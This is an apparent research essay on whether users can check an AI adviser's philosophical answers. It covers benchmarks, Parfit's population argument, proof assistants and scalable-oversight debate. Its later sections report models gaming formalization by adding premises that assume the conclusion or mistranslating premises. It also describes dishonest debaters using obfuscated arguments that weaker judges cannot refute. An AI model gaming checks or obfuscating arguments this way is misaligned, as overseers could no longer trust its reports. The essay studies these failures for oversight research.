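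Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, she should make the choice that would be the best news about how much money she will get. If she takes one box, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, she can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. So she should take one box. Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what her choice can bring about. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both, so she should take both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts Nozick's argument that both lines of reasoning seem valid. Philosophers still disagree about which is right.

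Each theory's recommendation, on the other hand, can be calculated. If the predictor tosses a coin, taking one box has an expected value of $500,000 and taking both has an expected value of $501,000, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both. An AI that had only learned to associate the theory with taking one box would get this wrong.

Oesterheld and several co-authors released a dataset of questions about such problems in 2024. The current benchmark, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of which Oesterheld wrote from scratch. According to Epoch AI, 407 have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked, and the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Random guessing gets 40% of the 407 right. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, gets 98%, so the test can no longer distinguish the best models well.

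The 2024 paper also compared the two kinds of question. According to the forum post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, models that did better on the answerable questions were more likely to take one box, as were models with higher scores on general tests. An informal experiment from 2025, *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, found that every model tested took one box.

Abler models' lean toward taking one box would be some evidence that doing so is rational if it came from following the arguments better. But a reply to the 2025 post suggests another explanation. Some models called the predictor "Omega" and framed the question as "CDT" versus "EDT". People write this way on LessWrong, an online forum where taking one box is a popular answer, and the commenter doubted that most philosophers would. Stronger models may have absorbed more of what that forum teaches. They would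 then lean toward one box whether or not it is right, so the lean's likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

It isn't clear that the models lean towards a theory. The 2026 post also reports their answers to the Smoking Lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking. Causal decision theory says that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, since it can't give them the lesion. Evidential decision theory, on the usual reading, says to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have it. The models took one box and chose to smoke, and neither theory, on its usual reading, recommends both choices. Functional decision theory, which LessWrong users developed, does. It tells people to choose as if they were settling the output of their decision procedure everywhere it is run, including in the predictor's model of them. However, none of the models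 in the 2025 experiment mentioned this theory. The models may just have been giving the most popular answer to each puzzle.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* claims that both causal and evidential decision theory get the causal structure of Newcomb's problem wrong. If that is right, a model could score 98% on questions about what the two theories recommend and still have no good theory to apply.

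The user would face the same difficulty if she learned that more capable advisers say "yes" to her population question more often. They might understand population ethics better, or they might have learned more thoroughly from text whose authors tend to accept the total view.

### Logic with "must" and "may"

Moral arguments use words such as "must" and "may", and logicians have worked out rules for what follows from sentences that contain them. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on these rules. Without examples, GPT-4o, the strongest, got 84% of the single-premise problems right, compared with 94% of the corresponding problems about what is certain or possible, so it had more trouble with moral terms than with similar ones about knowledge. With one solved example of each pattern in the prompt, its score on the moral problems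 rose to 97%.

The most worrying result is that GPT-4o got 94% of problems right when the sentences fitted common sense, but 72% when they didn't, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on whether it sounds acceptable. Philosophical arguments often start from plausible premises and reach strange conclusions. An argument for the total view, for example, may conclude that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, happier one. An adviser with GPT-4o's weakness would tend to reject such an argument as invalid when the real dispute is about the premises.

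Some of the supposedly provable answers to these questions are debatable. Ozeki and colleagues count "You can choose to take care of your health" as following from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o disagreed because "can choose to" suggests that it is optional, and many English speakers would probably agree with GPT-4o. In standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of duty, "You must tell the truth" also implies "You must tell the truth or lie". Most people find this absurd, and Ozeki and colleagues depart from the theory by treating the inference as invalid. A tester who followed the theory would mark the same answers differently.

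Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used a theory of human reasoning to find questions that invite mistakes. According to the theory, people keep several possibilities in mind and drop some too early when new information seems to match one of them. In one example, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because John could have the queen while Sally has a king, but 60% of people in one study said that it did.

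The researchers generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy and gave them to 38 models. On average the models got 41% right, with scores from 19% to 92%. Their accuracy did not correlate with their standing in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. But a larger share of the higher-ranked models' mistakes were ones the theory predicts for people, with a correlation of 0.36, which is modest for 38 models. For most models, reversing the order of the premises removed a significant share of the fallacies, even though order makes no difference to what follows.

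Because the benchmark consists entiry of traps, it is a poor measure of how often a model reasons badly in general. The scores are also weak evidence about current systems, since the newest models in the study were from early 2025 and those that Ozeki and colleagues tested were older still. The study is more useful as a reminder that a model can improve in general ability without improving on every test of reasoning.

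### Abler models do better at nearly everything

That result is unusual. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is a problem for using answerable philosophy as a proxy. If models with high scores on Newcomb questions are also better judges of arguments, the reason may be that both scores reflect general ability, and coding scores might have predicted argument ratings just as well.

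Statisticians deal with this by calculating a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would be related among models with the same general ability. Let r be the correlation between the two tests, and let a and b be each test's correlation with general ability:

partial correlation = (r − a × b) ÷ √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.85 and each correlates at 0.9 with general ability. Then the partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is (0.85 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81), or 0.04 ÷ 0.19, which is a weak 0.21 or so. Among models of equal ability, differences on one test would account for about 4% of the variation on the other (0.21 squared).

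The partial correlation of 0.21 is also hard to estimate. With 40 models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.49, so a researcher couldn't rule out that the tests have no specific connection. If each test correlated with general ability at 0.93 instead of 0.9, the partial correlation would be −0.11. A noisy measure of general ability would also leave some of the effect of ability in the partial correlation, making the specific connection look stronger than it is.

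How much this matters depends on what the user is deciding. If she is choosing between an old model and a new one, she can use nearly any test to find the better judge of arguments, and it doesn't matter why the test works. If she is choosing between two leading models that are about equally capable, the partial correlation is the relevant figure, and a higher score on Newcomb questions should hardly affect her choice. The partial correlation is also the relevant figure when a developer trains a model specifically on answerable philosophy, because this training can raise the score without making the model more capable in general.

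General ability doesn't explain everything, though. Cooper and colleagues note that Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash are their companies' best models on many other benchmarks but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Fable 5 answered nearly every Newcomb question correctly but still came behind Opus 5 on the index, which depends mostly on judging arguments. This comparison covers only two models, and the researchers substituted Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused a question, but it suggests that mastering the answerable part of decision theory doesn't guarantee the best judgement on the rest.

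### Does training on checkable tasks improve judgement?

Comparing finished models can't show whether training on one kind of task improves performance on another. The cleanest experiment would be to train one of two copies of a model further on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and then have both copies rate philosophical arguments.

Cooper and colleagues came fairly close to this in their 2025 study. AI companies train "reasoning" models, mostly on checkable problems, to write out long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers compared ten pairs of models in which only one of each pair reasons this way. Reasoning helped in six pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. On average, it reduced the ranking error by about 0.001, while the margin of error on each score was around 0.02. The researchers' best guess is that the training doesn't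 generalise from mathematics and code to conceptual questions.

The comparison doesn't quite establish this. In six of the pairs, the two members were the same model with its reasoning switched on or off. Both had been through the same training, so any improvement in judgement from that training would show up in both scores and cancel out. The other four pairs compared separately trained models, which is a better test. The reasoning models did better in three of these, and the average improvement over all four was 0.003. OpenAI's results look more favourable to transfer. Its reasoning model o3 had an error of 0.094, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4.1, which came out in the same week and doesn't reason this way. But the two models may differ in many other respects, so the gap could have a different cause. The evidence is therefore weak both for and against transfer.

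Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, studied a related kind of transfer, in which AI checkers that work on questions with known answers are used on questions without them. They gathered 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and had models attempt them. They then built checkers that ask an AI in several ways whether an answer is correct and accept it only if it passes every round. They developed these on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers, and tested them unchanged on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had accepted answers. The checkers were about as accurate there as on the exam, a small success for transfer.

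On the exam, about 13% of the models' answers were right. By the reported figures, the main checker, built on o3, passed roughly 34% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 3, and 31% of the answers that passed were right. On the unanswered questions, 144 answers passed. People could check 91 of them, and 10 (11%) were right. Many of the wrong ones cited references that don't exist.

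The drop from 31% to 11% could have happened without the checker getting worse. With the same likelihood ratio of 3, it would occur if only about 4% of the models' answers to the unanswered questions were right to begin with, which is plausible for questions this hard. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would also have to check a sample of the answers that failed.

This test was still easier than the one the user faces. Nie and colleagues kept only questions that an AI judge considered objective and verifiable, so people could go through the answers that passed and find the 10 good ones. If an AI checker passed the adviser's "yes" on the population question, she could not find out whether it was like those 10 or like the other 81.

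## Checking the argument: valid steps and disputed premises

The user can ask the adviser to write out an argument for its "yes" and examine that argument instead of relying on the adviser's scores. An argument's premises are the claims it starts from and doesn't prove. The argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. Unusually for philosophy, people on opposite sides of a dispute can check whether an argument is valid and get the same result.

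A careful check has five steps:

1. List every premise, including any that the adviser left out because it seemed obvious.
2. Restate each step so that it is clear which earlier lines it relies on.
3. Check that each step follows from those lines, by hand or with software.
4. Check that the important words keep one meaning throughout.
5. Judge how likely each premise is to be true.

### Parfit's argument, line by line

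In 1984, the British philosopher Derek Parfit published the best-known argument for the adviser's answer. The argument compares three imaginary populations in which every life is worth living.

| Population | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100, 10 billion at 40 | 1,400 billion | 70 |
| B | 20 billion at 75 | 1,500 billion | 75 |

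As Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the quality of life*, presents it, adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make an outcome worse, so A+ is not worse than A. Moving from A+ to B then helps the worse-off more than it costs the better-off. With these numbers, ten billion people gain 35 each and ten billion lose 25 each. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A+ is not worse than A (the addition premise).
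2. B is better than A+ (the levelling premise).
3. Of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good (completeness).
4. If X is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is better than Z (transitivity).
5. So A+ is at least as good as A (from lines 1 and 3).
6. So B is better than A (from lines 2, 4 and 5).

Each step follows. But many people also believe that B is worse than A, because everyone in A has a far better life than anyone in B. This quality claim contradicts line 6, so nobody can consistently accept it along with lines 1 to 4. Philosophers call this conflict the mere addition paradox.

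Repeating the argument makes its conclusion harder to accept. Each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by a quarter, so after ten rounds there are about 10 trillion people at a welfare level of 5.6. Parfit named the end point the repugnant conclusion, and critics use this ranking of vast populations as an objection to the total view. It is also a problem for people who aren't utilitarians. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out that most people think we have some obligation to make the world better, and anyone who thinks so needs a view about which populations are better.

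Line 3 is easy to leave out, because "not worse than" sounds like another way of saying "at least as good as". The two are equivalent for heights but may not be for value. Someone might think that a career as a judge is neither better nor worse than a career as a musician, but that the two aren't exactly equal either, since a small pay rise for the judge wouldn't make that career the better one. Qizilbash (2007), in *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness*, defends a response of this kind to Parfit, on which two populations can be "on a par".

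Without line 3, the argument shows only that B is not worse than A. (If A were better than B, it would also be better than A+, since B is better than A+. That would contradict the addition premise.) The user asked whether the larger population can be better, so the adviser's "yes" no longer follows. The result doesn't support the quality claim either, because B still isn't worse than A. The philosopher John Broome objects to views like Qizilbash's on roughly these grounds. If adding people is neutral in this loose sense, he calls the neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out real losses, such as the 25 points that each of the original ten billion people gives up. Qizilbash replies that the objection isn't decisive.

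The argument must also use "better" and "worse" in the same sense in lines 1 and 2, or it will look valid without proving its conclusion. The addition premise is attractive partly because A+ is worse for nobody. The original ten billion are as happy as before, and the others have lives worth living. But if "better" means that some people gain and nobody loses, the levelling premise is false, because the original ten billion lose. It can be true only if "better" means better overall, after weighing gains against losses. The addition premise must then be true in the same sense, and a critic could say that the inequality in A+ makes it worse overall even though it harms no one.

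### Valid arguments for opposite answers

Suppose the adviser passes all these checks. It has used one meaning throughout, stated completeness and transitivity, and made no logical mistake. An adviser that answered "no" could do the same by starting from different claims.

| Claims accepted | What follows, given completeness and transitivity | Who might argue this way |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and levelling | B is better than A | A defender of the total view |
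| Levelling and quality | A+ is worse than A | A defender of the average view, among others |
| Addition and quality | B is worse than A+ | Someone who thinks that equality can't make up for losing the very best lives |

All three arguments are valid, and each has a premise that contradicts the conclusion of another. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued for a fourth option, which is to keep all three claims and give up transitivity, though this raises other questions. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, notes that people disagree even about what would count as a solution.

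An adviser with the wrong answer can produce a valid argument about as easily as one with the right answer, so passing a validity check is little evidence that the answer is right (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). If the argument fails the check, it gives the user no reason to believe the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true, because people often give bad arguments for true claims.

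The quality claim, the addition premise, the levelling premise and transitivity can't all be true. Since at most three of them are true, her probabilities for the four can't add up to more than 300%. If she began by giving each of them 90%, the total is 360%, and she has to remove at least 60 points. She could cut the quality claim to 30%, cut the addition premise to 30%, or take 15 points from each of the four, and logic doesn't determine which.

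### How much confidence the premises pass on

The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as the combination of all its premises:

P(conclusion) ≥ P(all the premises are true)

Suppose a valid argument has six premises, each 90% likely. If the premises are independent, meaning that learning some are true doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Without independence, the argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 40% likely. Each premise has a 10% chance of being false, and in the worst case no two are false together, so there is a 60% chance that one of them is false. To guarantee a conclusion that is at least 90% likely without assuming independence, six equally likely premises would each need to be more than 98% likely.

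These figures are minimums, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it has a false premise. Someone who gives the premises a combined probability of 53% may reasonably be more confident than that in the conclusion if she has other evidence for it.

Parfit's argument has four premises. Suppose the user gives the addition premise 80%, the levelling premise 90%, transitivity 90% and completeness 80%. If the premises are independent, her probability for the conclusion should be at least about 52%. If they aren't, it could be as low as 40%. She began at 50%, so a valid argument from four premises that she finds quite plausible needn't change her probability at all.

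The adviser could make the argument look stronger by stating only two premises and leaving completeness and transitivity implicit. The conclusion would be no more probable, but a reader who multiplied the probabilities of the two stated premises, 80% and 90%, would get 72%. This is why listing all the premises, including the implicit ones, comes before judging them.

### Gödel's proof of God

Programs called proof assistants can do part of the checking. Lean and Isabelle are two widely used examples. Someone writes definitions, premises and a proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check proofs too long or intricate for people to check reliably, and a few researchers have used them on philosophical arguments.

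Their most famous case is the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. In 1970 he showed a sketch of it to a fellow logician, Dana Scott, who soon discussed a slightly modified version in a seminar. Gödel's manuscript turned up later among his papers. The argument defines a God-like being as one that has every "positive" property and concludes that such a being necessarily exists.

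In 2013, Leo-II, a program that searches for proofs automatically, found that the premises in Gödel's manuscript contradict each other. Philosophers had discussed the argument for about four decades, but Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo reported in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) that nobody had noticed the contradiction before. They needed a long time to understand the program's proof and reconstruct it in Isabelle.

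The contradiction comes from Gödel's definition of an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily brings with it every property the thing has. Nothing can have an empty property, such as being different from oneself, so it is trivially true that anything that had it would also be wise, or green, or anything else. By this definition, the empty property is therefore an essence of everything.

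Gödel also defined necessary existence. A thing has it if, for each of the thing's essences, something must have that essence. The empty property is an essence of everything, and nothing can have it, so nothing can have necessary existence. But Gödel assumed that necessary existence is a positive property, and that whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive. A property that nothing can have trivially implies every other property, so the empty property and its opposite, being identical to oneself, are both positive. This contradicts another of his premises, that only one of any pair of opposites can be positive.

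Scott's version doesn't have this problem, because his definition requires a thing to have its own essence. According to Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel-Paleo, he added the clause for cosmetic reasons. Benzmüller (2020) writes that Scott fixed the inconsistency "unknowingly".

Gödel's original argument was, strictly speaking, valid, but its premises were contradictory, and anything follows from contradictory premises, including the existence of God. So a check for validity should come with a check that the premises can all be true together. Isabelle includes a tool called Nitpick that searches for a small imaginary situation in which every premise holds. For the repaired premises, it found one with a single possible world and a single being.

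Using automated provers and Isabelle, researchers confirmed that Scott's conclusion follows from his premises. They also found that the premises imply a modal collapse, meaning that whatever is true is necessarily true. If it is raining in Vienna, for example, it had to rain. Most people would reject a premise because of this, but Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, think it reasonable to assume that Gödel wanted this result. In a mailing-list thread, *Odifreddi*, Benzmüller mentions versions by other logicians that avoid it. The researchers used software to show that the collapse follows, but people still had to decide whether to accept it or give up a premise.

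Benzmüller and Scott also rewrote Gödel's premises to be about negative properties instead of positive ones. They could then prove that an "Evil-like" being necessarily exists and has the same properties as the God-like being. Isabelle treats "positive" as a label whose only meaning comes from the premises, so renaming it doesn't affect the proof. The proof of Parfit's argument would also stay the same if A, A+ and B were people and "better" meant "taller". The checker therefore can't confirm that either argument is about goodness.

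### What gets lost in translation

Lean and Isabelle can't check an argument in English until someone translates it into formal language. The adviser could now do this itself. That would save the user a lot of work, but the translation would be another place where the adviser makes choices she might not see.

Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, translated the mere addition paradox into Isabelle. They treat each population as a statement that can be true in various possible worlds, and rank the worlds from better to worse. They translate "A+ is at least as good as A" as "if A or A+ is to exist, A+ is permissible", which means that A+ exists in some of the best worlds with A or A+.

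This requires a definition of "best", a word that doesn't appear in the original claims. A best world could be one that is at least as good as every alternative, or one that no alternative beats. The definitions agree when every pair of worlds is comparable, but if two worlds can't be compared, neither is best on the first definition and both may be best on the second. Parent and Benzmüller found that if the ranking of worlds is transitive, the three claims about populations contradict each other on the first definition but can all be true on the second, provided that there is an endless series of better and better worlds. With a finite number of worlds, the claims contradict each other on the second definition too. Isabelle's tools confirmed this for up to seven worlds, and Parent and Benzmüller proved it by hand for every finite number.

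They discuss this choice openly, and the software makes it easy to rerun the check with a different definition. Two other features of the translation are less obvious. First, the researchers justify the addition premise by writing that A+ is "not worse than (and hence at least as good as)" A. This is the step that needs completeness, and they take it in English, before the software checks anything. Second, their formal premises don't state that the three populations exclude each other. In the first situation that Nitpick found to satisfy all three claims, one world contains both A and A+, although no world can have exactly 10 billion people and exactly 20 billion. Neither feature undermines the main result, but they show how much careful specialists can miss.

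Few, if any, studies have measured how faithfully language models translate philosophical arguments. The nearest evidence comes from short logic problems. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 such problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, then prove that the conclusion followed, prove that it was false, or report that neither could be shown. Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of what they wrote, depending on the model and the instructions.

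To test for cheating, the researchers told the models to prove each conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. If the premises are consistent and translated faithfully, at most one of these proofs can succeed. On the larger set of 203 problems, each model produced both proofs for only 7 to 11. Eight problems were faulty, mostly because their English premises contradicted each other, and excluding them reduced the count to between 0 and 4 per model. When told to prove something that didn't follow, the models usually reported failure.

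The results were worse when the researchers split the task, so that a model first fixed its translation and then had to find a proof from it. GPT-5 added premises in the second stage in 107 of 909 attempts, and more than half of these additions assumed the conclusion. A reader can catch this by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage, which a reader can't catch that way. In one problem it read a premise about winning at a place as one about winning at an event, after noting in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". In another it turned a design *by* Max into a design that Max adores, and the AI judge that checked the translations missed the mistake.

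Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined translations of mathematical statements that Lean accepted but an older model, GPT-5.2, judged unfaithful. For most of the systems tested, the majority of these were real errors. But for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the newest, a closer review of 54 rejected translations found only 4 real errors.

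Success in mathematics may not carry over to philosophy. Mathematicians have large libraries of agreed definitions, so a model translating "prime number" into formal language has a standard to follow. No such library exists for "worth living" or "better overall". Even in logic, according to the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), researchers have no single agreed definition of the translation task.

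*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows how a phrase that looks harmless can change meaning when translated into Lean. One of its examples is a sentence that assumes something exists. The Lean version passes the check without establishing that it does. Ethical arguments often contain such phrases. For example, "We should choose the best population" assumes that there is a best one, but there isn't if larger populations keep getting better without limit.

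A formal proof can also reach the right conclusion by a different route from the argument it is supposed to represent. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that researchers often leave the proof to automatic search, which looks for any sequence of steps that works. It describes a system that follows the written proof more closely by splitting it into segments and translating each one. Any correct proof is enough to show that a theorem is true, but a user who wants to know whether the adviser's stated reasons support its answer needs a proof that uses those reasons.

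She could borrow Kim and colleagues' test. She would have the adviser translate its premises into formal language once, keep that translation fixed, and ask separately for a proof that B is better than A and a proof that it isn't. If both proofs worked, either the premises would contradict each other or something would have changed between the two attempts. She should also translate the formal premises back into English, or ask someone who hasn't seen the original to do so, and look for any she wouldn't have agreed to.

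### The arguments an adviser leaves out

An adviser could pass all these tests and still mislead the user by presenting only one of the valid arguments. If it gives her Parfit's argument and never mentions the quality claim, each line will be correct and the translation may be perfect, but she won't learn that equally valid arguments lead to the opposite answer. The risk is greatest when she knows little about the subject, because she can't notice the absence of an argument she has never heard of.

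She can partly remedy this by asking the adviser, or preferably a different one, for the strongest valid argument for "no" that uses the same definitions, and then comparing the premises. She may still miss a flaw in a long argument by a more skilled arguer. If the reply starts from the levelling premise and the quality claim, the two arguments share the premises about levelling, completeness and transitivity. They differ on whether ten billion extra lives at a welfare level of 40 make the world worse, and on whether B is worse than A.

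She can then ask for arguments about the addition premise. These will have their own premises, such as the claim that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for nobody, and she can check them in the same way. Each round may turn up a mistake or a claim that she is sure is false. If none does, she will eventually reach a claim whose only support is that the adviser finds it plausible, and she can't learn from checking the steps whether she should find it plausible too.

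## Whether readers can judge an argument by a better arguer

A user who checks every step of the adviser's argument can still miss a mistake if the adviser argues much better than she does. But people can sometimes judge skills they lack. For example, people who can't play the violin can often tell a good violinist from a bad one. Bentham's Bulldog claims that the same is true of philosophy, and that it is easier to see that Parfit does very good philosophy than to do it at his level. If so, the user could judge the adviser's case for "yes" even though she couldn't have written it.

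### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog bases a training scheme called the escalating ladder on this premise. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers modify the AIs to score better. If philosophers can recognise work somewhat above their own level, this should produce AIs that are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders try to ignore whether they agree with a conclusion, although a wild enough conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, can count as evidence of bad reasoning.

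The premise that each generation can recognise better philosophy in the next has to hold at every step. If each generation had a 90% chance of being able to do this, to use an invented figure, and one failure undermined all the later steps, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ability might run out at some level but would be a bit surprised if it stopped abruptly, since people can recognise better work than their own in other fields.

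A commenter under the Forethought post quoted the premise and asked why anyone should think it is true, adding, "This is not at all obvious to me." Parfit is a less convincing example than he seems, because someone who reads him today knows his reputation and can draw on decades of objections and replies. It would be stronger evidence if readers in 1984 could have picked his manuscript out of a pile of competent anonymous ones. Even that would only show that they could recognise his skill, since many philosophers who admire Parfit think some of his conclusions are false.

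Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this danger. If the ideal Kantian philosopher is neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, the ladder could produce brilliant advisers who never agree about the population question. He replies that enough competence in biology lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true, and that enough competence in philosophy may do the same for moral theories. But biologists could check evolution against fossils and living species. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, raises the possibility that philosophy, and ethics in particular, is harder to evaluate than other research that experiments can't settle.

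### Sudoku and chess

A finished sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. If philosophical arguments were like sudokus, a reader could confirm that an argument was good without having the skill to write it.

Confirming that a chess move is the best one, by contrast, takes the same work as finding it. A player has to compare the move with the alternatives by working out how the opponent could reply to each, how to answer those replies, and so on. Computer scientists put both tasks in the same class of very hard problems, in which the work can grow exponentially with the size of the board.

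Checking an argument in philosophy may be more like checking a chess move than a completed sudoku. To know that the adviser's argument succeeds, the user would need to know that every objection has a good reply, that the reply survives every objection to it, and so on. Broome's objection that neutrality is "greedy" and Qizilbash's reply are two turns in one such exchange. If there are three serious responses at each turn, there are 729 possible exchanges after six turns and about 59,000 after ten.

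Readers don't always have to follow every objection and reply. Some objections are decisive and fairly easy to confirm once someone has found them, as when a chess player points out that a move loses the queen. A good argument also tends to give a general reason that answers many objections at once, and a conclusion that rested only on having tried every alternative wouldn't teach anyone much. Chess players use general principles in the same way, such as keeping the king safe, and learn which to trust and when to break them by seeing who wins. Results also let a beginner recognise a grandmaster without understanding any of the moves. Philosophers have no comparable results for testing their principles or identifying the best arguers.

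### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

One way to help a weaker judge is to have a second AI attack the first one's answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. The hope is that the two AIs will narrow a huge question down to a small one that a person can settle. For example, one AI writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a certain function will return the wrong value. They trace the disagreement to a single step, and then to which version of a software library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

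In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. The dishonest debaters were evasive and changed what their words meant halfway through. The researchers found rules to deal with these tricks, but not with what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is correct and neither side knows where the mistake is.

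Their simplest example is about a very large number that a quick test shows not to be prime. A dishonest debater claims it is prime, and argues that it has no factors below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which without finding a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers this large. When she defends her own answer by proving that the quick test is reliable, the dishonest debater can say her proof must contain a mistake, though he can't say where. The judge sees two complicated arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains a flaw but can't point to it.

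Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably learn to see through this particular example. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they saw no obvious way to tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments were long too, and one had more than 20 parts before the debater had finished a single branch.

Suppose that the adviser defends one of its premises with a 100-step argument, and that the user has time to check ten steps chosen at random. If the argument is wrong because of a single bad step, she has a 10% chance of finding it. An argument with no bad steps always passes her check and the flawed one passes 90% of the time, so a pass should raise her confidence in the argument only from 50% to about 53%. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least ten steps were bad, an argument with that many bad steps would pass at most about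 33% of the time, and a pass would raise her confidence from 50% to at least 75%. Barnes and Christiano likewise conclude that people can trust large arguments that would survive a few mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that being unable to find the flaw hurts whoever made the long argument. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each claim is. The prover then has to pick a claim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. Suppose there are ten claims, one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each claim 90% and still give the argument as a whole no chance of being right. Whichever claim the prover picks, the estimate is probably only ten points off, so the prover gains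 little by contesting it. If the prover splits that claim into ten more and hides a flaw among them, the error shrinks to about one point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with not much more computing power than a dishonest prover can beat it on average. But an honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a few bad studies won't change the majority, so an argument from that majority is stable. An argument that needs every step is less stable. If each of Parfit's four premises has a 1% chance of being wrong, the doubt about his conclusion is at most 4%, but with 100 steps it could reach 100%. An honest prover that has only unstable arguments will lose, because the rules don't provide a way to tell its argument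 from a dishonest one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved this result mathematically and ran no experiments. An early version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the six authors found and fixed. The proof also assumes that human judgement is correct about the smallest claims the debate reaches. On the population question, one of those claims might be that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for nobody, and people disagree about that as much as they do about the original question.

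### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers have tested whether people and AI models can judge arguments by stronger AIs. To score the judges, they used questions with known answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two answers to questions about the plots of science-fiction stories. They couldn't read the stories, but the AIs that argued for the answers could, and a tool confirmed whether the AIs' quotations were genuine. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning a single AI that argued for one of the answers (the correct one half the time), and 88% after reading a debate between two AIs.

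These results look good for debate, but one is worrying for someone with a single adviser. When the researchers made the AIs more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. The added persuasiveness strengthened a single adviser's case for the wrong answer more than its case for the right one.

The judges also had unusual help, because a genuine quotation from a story can settle a question about its plot. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as judges, mostly weaker than the models they were judging. It included tasks, such as mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judges had all the same information as the debaters. On those tasks, debate gave the judges little or no advantage over answering by themselves.

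Kenton and colleagues also let a single adviser argue for whichever answer it thought was right, which is the user's situation. The judges were about as likely to be convinced when the adviser was wrong as when it was right, so their being convinced was almost no evidence for its answer (a likelihood ratio of about 1). When a second AI argued against the adviser, judges were much better at noticing that it was wrong, though somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right.

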